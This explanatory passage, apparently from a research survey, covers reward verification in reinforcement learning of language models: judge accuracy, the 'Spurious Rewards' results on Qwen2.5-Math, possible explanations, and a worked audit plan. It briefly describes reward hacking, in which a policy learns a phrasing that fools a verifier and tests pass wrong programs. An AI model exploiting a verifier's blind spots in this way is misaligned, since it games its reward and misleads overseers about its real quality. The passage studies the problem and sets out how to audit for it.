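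Newer results show a loose connection between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Gupta and Joshi report that in *VerifyBench* (Yan et al., 2026), training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But although *xVerify* was much more accurate than Math-Verify, using it in training improved results by only 0.8 points. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025), a judge using checklists was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

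The gain from *xVerify* was probably small because policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their final answers in the expected format, which removed many of the errors that a more flexible verifier would have corrected. A verifier that corrects these errors scores higher on stored answers, even if the errors disappear early in training.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose one verifier passes 100 of 1,000 wrong answers at random, while another passes 10, all of which share a particular phrasing. The second looks ten times better on a test set. But if the policy can learn that phrasing, the second verifier may pass nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, while the first still passes one in ten.

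Checks on stored outputs can still be useful when the policy can't easily exploit the errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, checking 16 answers per programming task predicted which tests would pass wrong programs during training. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false passes.

### Why a better test score doesn't validate a reward

It might seem safer to ignore the reward's accuracy and check whether the trained policy improves on an independent benchmark. Yet a policy can improve even when the reward carries no information, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried five rewards on that model, and its scores on two sets of mathematics problems rose by the following numbers of points:

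| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 | not given |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

A designer who had tried only one of the last three rewards could easily have concluded that it worked. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than rewarding by coin toss. The advantage of correct answers was clearer on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

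Researchers have proposed three explanations, the first of which concerns GRPO's clipping rule. With random rewards, training raises each answer's probability as often as it lowers it, so the changes should cancel. But suppose the rule stops an update once a word's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 can fall by 20% but can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. For such a word, clipping limits some of the decreases and none of the increases, so the model's common habits become more common. Shao and colleagues identify one such habit in Qwen, which writes Python code as part of its reasoning without running it. It did this in 65% of answers before training and over 90% afterwards.

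Shao and colleagues found that the original model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Those figures imply an overall score of 49.4%. If every answer had contained code, with the same accuracy, the score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%. More frequent code can therefore account for only about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless training also made the model more accurate when it used code.

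The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have appeared in the training data. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards produced stable gains on these problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. The weaker results on AIME 2025 fit this explanation, though those problems may simply have been harder to improve on.

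The third is that a strong enough model from any family can benefit from random updates. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the clipping effect was too small to provide a useful signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improved too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt matters. It trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of word fragments, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Results differed sharply between the two prompts, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the difference to the instruction, which can draw out useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce. Memorised training problems can't explain this result, because the prompts contained no real problems, but memorised test answers could still have inflated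 Qwen's scores on older benchmarks.

All three effects may contribute. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

The starting score can also be misleading. If it is too low, some of the apparent gain from training comes from how the original model was evaluated. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes produce a high score before any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

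### A worked audit

Suppose a designer wants to train a model to answer science questions using rewards from a language-model judge, and experts can grade some of the answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol that covers most of what the designer needs. The following plan applies it to this case.

1. Record the judge's exact version, its instructions and the way it finds the final answer. Do the same for the grader used in evaluation, because Gupta and Joshi report that changing how a program extracts answers can shift scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.
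2. Run rewrite tests on the starting policy's answers, and repeat them on the trained policy's answers.
3. Have experts grade a random sample of the policy's answers at the start and end of training, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Calculate the false positive and false negative rates each time.
4. Repeat the training with a coin toss as the reward, and again with a reward for format alone.
5. Carry out all the runs on at least two model families.

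The size of the sample in the third step depends on the change the designer wants to detect. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong answers at the start, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers needed each time is

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.10 · 0.90 + 0.15 · 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The experts have to grade right answers as well, since nobody knows in advance which are wrong. As the policy improves, its mistakes become rarer, so the experts have to grade more answers to find the same number of mistakes. To find 680 wrong answers, they need to grade about 1,130 if 60% are wrong at the start, and 3,400 if only 20% are wrong at the end.

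This assumes one answer per question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of Qwen2.5 in which the verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question were correlated at 0.53, though question difficulty may explain part of the correlation. By the formula for correlated judges, eight such answers provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Experts' time is therefore better spent checking answers to more questions than checking more answers to each question.

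A test that finds no exploit can still miss a rare one. If none of the 680 wrong answers fools the judge in a particular way, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.44% of wrong answers would. Training could still make that exploit common and increase the judge's errors, so the designer should also grade smaller samples during training.

For the homework assistant, where the trusted verdict is a later exam, it would make sense to use a smaller sample and look only for large effects.

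The training runs in the last two steps show how much the reward contributed. Suppose scores on a benchmark newer than both models rise by these amounts, averaged over three runs each:

| Reward | First model family | Second model family |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 12 | 6 |
| A coin toss | 9 | 0 |
| Format alone | 8 | 1 |

The first family gained more in total, but only 3 points more than it gained from a coin toss. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, that difference has a standard error of about 1.6, so three runs aren't enough to establish it. The 6-point difference in the second family is much better evidence that the judge's verdicts helped.
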